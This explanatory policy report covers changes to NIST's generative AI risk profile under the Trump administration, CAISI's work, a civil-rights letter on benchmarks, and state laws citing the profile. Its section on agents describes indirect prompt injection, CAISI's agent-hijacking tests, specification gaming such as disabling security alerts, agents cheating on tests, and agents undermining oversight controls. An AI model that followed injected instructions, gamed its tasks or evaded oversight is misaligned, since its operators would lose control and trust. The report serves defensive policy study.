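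On information integrity, the administration still wants federal work on deceptive content when the source is a forger or a foreign government. NIST was still testing tools that detect deepfakes and planned to release data and a benchmark for forensic examiners in September 2026, so that courts could rely on their findings. The Action Plan also directed NIST to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and CAISI has reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek advance such narratives. The administration seems to object to federal guidance on misinformation in general, where the speaker may be an American expressing an opinion.

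Both administrations also objected to "bias", but they meant different things by it. In the profile, NIST meant systems that treat groups of people unequally, while Trump usually means systems that promote a political view. In Executive Order 14319, signed the day the Action Plan was released, he counted "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the DEI concepts he did not want in AI models. NIST's 2024 definition of harmful bias refers to "historical, societal, and systemic biases", wording that would be hard to keep under that approach. But Trump also listed discrimination by race or sex as something to avoid, so a narrower entry on direct discrimination might survive.

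A broad revision would affect much of the profile's advice, since more than a quarter of the suggested actions are tagged for harmful bias and about a third for information integrity. But many of the information integrity actions involve recording where content came from, which also helps against fraud, so NIST could keep them under another heading.

### Arguments for and against the deletions

The administration's main reason was that the government should not promote political views through technology. The Action Plan states that AI bought by the government must reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas", according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. In Executive Order 14319, Trump cited an AI model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings.

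This argument is a serious one for misinformation, because someone has to decide what counts as misinformation, and even voluntary federal advice may encourage companies to suppress claims that later turn out to be true. It applies best to disputed questions in politics or medicine, and is much weaker for the profile's own example, a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, because nobody had a legitimate interest in people believing it. The instruction does not cover confabulation, so NIST can still advise a law firm to check whether its chatbot has invented a case.

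The White House wanted references to climate change removed mostly because it wanted to build data centers and power plants quickly, and in the plan it rejected "radical climate dogma". NIST could keep its advice on measuring the energy models use and drop the environmental argument for it, since an organisation may want this information for other reasons, such as the size of its electricity bill.

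An anonymous researcher who worked with AISI told Wired that without attention to fairness and safety, ordinary users should expect discriminatory and irresponsible AI. This was a prediction and is not evidence of harm. A more practical objection is that federal statutes still prohibit discrimination in housing and employment, even though the guidance has changed. A landlord who stops testing a tenant-screening system because NIST no longer recommends testing may not learn of a problem until a rejected applicant sues.

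The administration had weakened part of that legal threat in April 2025, when Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which don't require proof that anyone intended to discriminate. Private plaintiffs and some state officials can still bring such cases, so companies still have a reason to keep testing. But a small company that relies on federal guidance and enforcement to decide whether to test would now have less encouragement from either.

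Industry groups mainly wanted continuity. On 13 February 2026 the American Bankers Association, BSA and seven other associations wrote to Commerce Department officials, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). They expected "targeted modifications" and asked the department to preserve the AI RMF's "core structure and functions". They argued mainly that the framework provides a common language and lets companies use the same voluntary approach in different states and countries. They added that companies had invested heavily in putting it into practice.

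In the passages that ABA Banking Journal quotes, the associations neither defended nor opposed the three subjects. This fits industry's position in 2024, when it complained about the burden of the profile's actions, not the choice of risks. A bank that has organised its policies around the govern, map, measure and manage functions would find it expensive to switch to a new set, but it could easily adjust if a few paragraphs were removed.

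### What NIST had changed by late 2026

NIST updated the profile's web page on 8 April 2026, but the only obvious change is the addition of that date. The title, authors, abstract and keywords are the same as in a copy from December 2025, and NIST still states that it wrote the profile "pursuant to President Biden's Executive Order". The update may have been purely technical.

NIST made more noticeable changes to its main page on the AI RMF. Between January 2025 and June 2026, it removed a mention of the 2023 order and a link to a State Department guide on AI and human rights. In June 2026, NIST still described the profile and its purpose in the same words, and the document was still available on its server.

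The page also had a new sentence, "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised." In March, NIST had listed the revised framework among its future products. In August, more than a year after the Action Plan, it still described the new version as "in progress". During the revision, NIST was also extending the existing framework with another profile, on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, and released a concept note for it on 7 April 2026.

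On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications, reports and policy documents, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. For now the new term covers the same systems as the old one. The order does not alter documents that agencies have already issued, so the profile keeps its title, but a revised version would probably get a new one.

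By October CAISI had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used by NSA (2026). In November the Associated Press reported that a White House office had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the center's independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The center also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

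These reports are about the center, not NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which is responsible for the AI RMF and wrote the profile. They don't show that the White House is secretly directing the revision. The White House had already given its main instruction publicly in the Action Plan.

### The civil-rights letter of March 2026

NIST AI 800-2, one of CAISI's drafts from this period, is about automated benchmarks. These are fixed sets of tasks on which a computer scores a model, so that different people can run the same test and compare results. On 31 March 2026, the last day for comments, 18 organisations responded to the draft in the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA)'s *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The other signatories included EPIC and the Center for Democracy & Technology.

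The coalition praised the effort to make tests valid and repeatable, but thought the draft gave too little guidance on testing for discrimination. NFHA had tried the draft's approach by asking several language models to recommend houses to people looking for a home, then checking for racial bias and *steering*, which means directing buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race.

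It found that the most important decisions came at the start, when the evaluator chooses what to measure. If an evaluator checks only whether the recommended houses fit each buyer's budget, a model could pass while sending Black and white buyers with the same budget to different parts of a city. Running the test more carefully or more often would not reveal this, because the test never compares the two groups.

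NFHA staff also checked the raw data by hand and found hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA had used another language model to score the answers, and it warned that such a test stops working if the model's provider retires it. NFHA and the other signatories therefore wanted NIST to recommend human review, red-teaming and field tests as well as benchmarks.

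They asked NIST to define discriminatory output as a kind of worst-case behaviour that evaluators must check for when a system is used in a field covered by civil-rights law. They also wanted test results broken down by race, sex, disability and other protected traits, new benchmarks in areas such as housing, lending, employment and criminal justice, and advice on what to do when a test shows that a system is harmful or unfit for its purpose.

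In its letter, the coalition asks NIST to "require" several of these things, which NIST cannot do in voluntary guidance, but the main criticism is still a good one. As the coalition pointed out, companies tend to improve what their tests measure, so a widely used method that omits discrimination may encourage developers to neglect it. For now, evaluators can supplement CAISI's guidance with the profile, which recommends comparing a system's performance across demographic groups. If NIST removes that advice when it revises the AI RMF and the profile, the gap in its guidance on discrimination will grow.

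CAISI's five areas of focus in March 2026 were the spread of AI through the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Discrimination was not among them. When NIST reorganised its AI consortium that spring, however, it announced six task groups, according to FedScoop, including one on "bias and limitations of generative tools" and another on chemical and biological security. The two subjects therefore appear together again on a NIST list, though it is unclear from the announcement whether the bias group will study discrimination, political slant or statistical error.

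### Agents and the return of misalignment

NIST had removed misaligned goals from the profile in July 2024, but the subject came back in 2026, when the agency asked the public how to secure AI agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises the request and the responses for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. It explains that NIST was concerned about attacks on agents, but also about agents that cause harm without being attacked, through "specification gaming or misaligned objectives".

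*Specification gaming* means doing what a task literally says in a way its author did not want, such as reducing the number of security warnings on a network by switching off the program that produces them. It is closely related to the mis-specified goals mentioned in NIST's April 2024 draft.

NIST referred respondents to several existing documents as foundations, including the profile and CAISI's unfinished guidance on misuse, and asked whether these documents needed additions for agents. The profile and the misuse guidance clearly need additions on misaligned goals, since neither covers the subject.

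NIST received about 400 submissions. Wallsten and Oh Lam, who covered more than 80 substantive ones, found that the most common request was to extend the existing frameworks rather than build a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and ITI all made this request. Respondents regarded *indirect prompt injection* as the main threat. An attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and the agent follows them when it reads the text.

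Two research organisations cited experiments in which attackers who adapted their methods got past models' defences more than 90% of the time. Many respondents therefore wanted at least one control outside the model that works by fixed rules. For example, a payment system could refuse any transfer above $1,000 that a person hasn't approved, however convincing the agent's request. The same control would limit the damage from a misaligned agent, because it applies whatever the agent's reason for the transfer.

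CAISI had been studying such attacks itself. It built a copy of an office software suite, used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files, and tested whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent working there. It then built a second system that varies the attacks and keeps the more successful ones, to measure how much effort it takes to defeat each model. According to NIST, Chinese models were much more vulnerable than leading American ones. CAISI has also published research on how agents cheat in tests to get higher scores, a form of specification gaming.

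In a separate project, NIST looked at how organisations should respond to AI incidents. After holding a workshop in May 2026, it planned to update its general guide on responding to computer incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It was considering one part on cyber incidents and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The distinction is useful because an AI agent can cause harm while using only the access its owner gave it. Anthropic and Microsoft had both told NIST that existing federal definitions of an incident do not fit such a case.

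In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, published ten voluntary practices for developers of the most advanced models. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices apply when agents act without instruction in ways that undermine the limits on a task or the controls that preserve human oversight. Under the practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agent before letting it resume work, and notify the government.

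This is much closer to loss of control than anything in the profile's final text. NIST began the work at its May workshop, so the agent incidents that companies disclosed later that year were not the original reason for it, though they may have made it more urgent.

The October practices are only for developers, and they cover only incidents during training and evaluation. A hospital that uses an agent to schedule operations would still find no advice on misaligned goals in the profile. In a 2026 keynote, Schlenoff, a specialist in robotics standards, listed the profile as guidance for generative AI and noted that no consensus standards for agents existed yet.

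### Where the profile still has legal effect

The clearest example is the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits certain uses of AI, including developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that cannot be cured.

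The law gives companies several defences, one of which names the profile. Under that defence, a company is not liable if it both discovers a violation through its own internal review and "substantially complies" with the most recent version of the profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. Other defences do not require compliance with the profile, such as the one for a company that discovers a violation through red-teaming.

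The meaning of substantial compliance is unclear, since NIST does not expect any organisation to take every suggested action. A court could have started with the actions labelled "foundational" in the April 2024 draft. Without that label, a Texas company is freer to choose its actions but less certain that a court will accept its choice.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act refers to the AI RMF, not the profile. As passed, it requires organisations that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to have a policy for managing the risk of discrimination. One way to judge that policy is to compare it with the latest version of the AI RMF, and following the framework can also support a legal defence. Legislators postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 to reconsider it, so the 2024 text is better evidence of how a state can use NIST's framework than of what Colorado now requires.

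State and federal policy had also moved far apart. In December 2025 Trump criticised the Colorado law in another executive order, arguing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. Colorado had relied on a federal framework to help prevent discrimination, and the White House had since told NIST to remove DEI from it.

Federal procurement now follows a different standard. Under Executive Order 14319, agencies should buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and the order does not use the profile to define either. A company could find that the order and the profile conflict. NIST criticised models that show too few women as chief executives, while Trump objected to the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". A developer that adjusts its chatbot to include more women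 in text about executives might be following NIST's advice but risking a federal contract.

Besides its possible role in negligence cases, the profile could affect companies through insurance and government contracts. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that insurers are likely to use NIST standards when deciding whom to cover, and that federal agencies are likely to copy them into procurement requirements. They were writing about future standards for AI agents and gave no cases involving the profile, but the same reasoning applies to it.

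The effect of a revised risk list would depend on how a law or contract refers to it. A contract that names the July 2024 text will probably continue to refer to that text, even if NIST replaces or withdraws it. The Texas law refers to the most recent version, so NIST could change the defence without any vote in Texas. If NIST removed harmful bias from the profile, a company accused of deliberate discrimination could comply with the profile without having followed any advice on bias. To use the defence, the company would still need to have discovered the violation itself, but it would have had less reason to look for one.

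The change to "super intelligence" could cause a smaller problem. The Texas law cites the profile by its full title, which includes "artificial intelligence" twice. If NIST issued a new version under another title, a company and the attorney general might disagree about whether it was the most recent version of the same document. The company could avoid the argument by following another recognised framework, such as the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.
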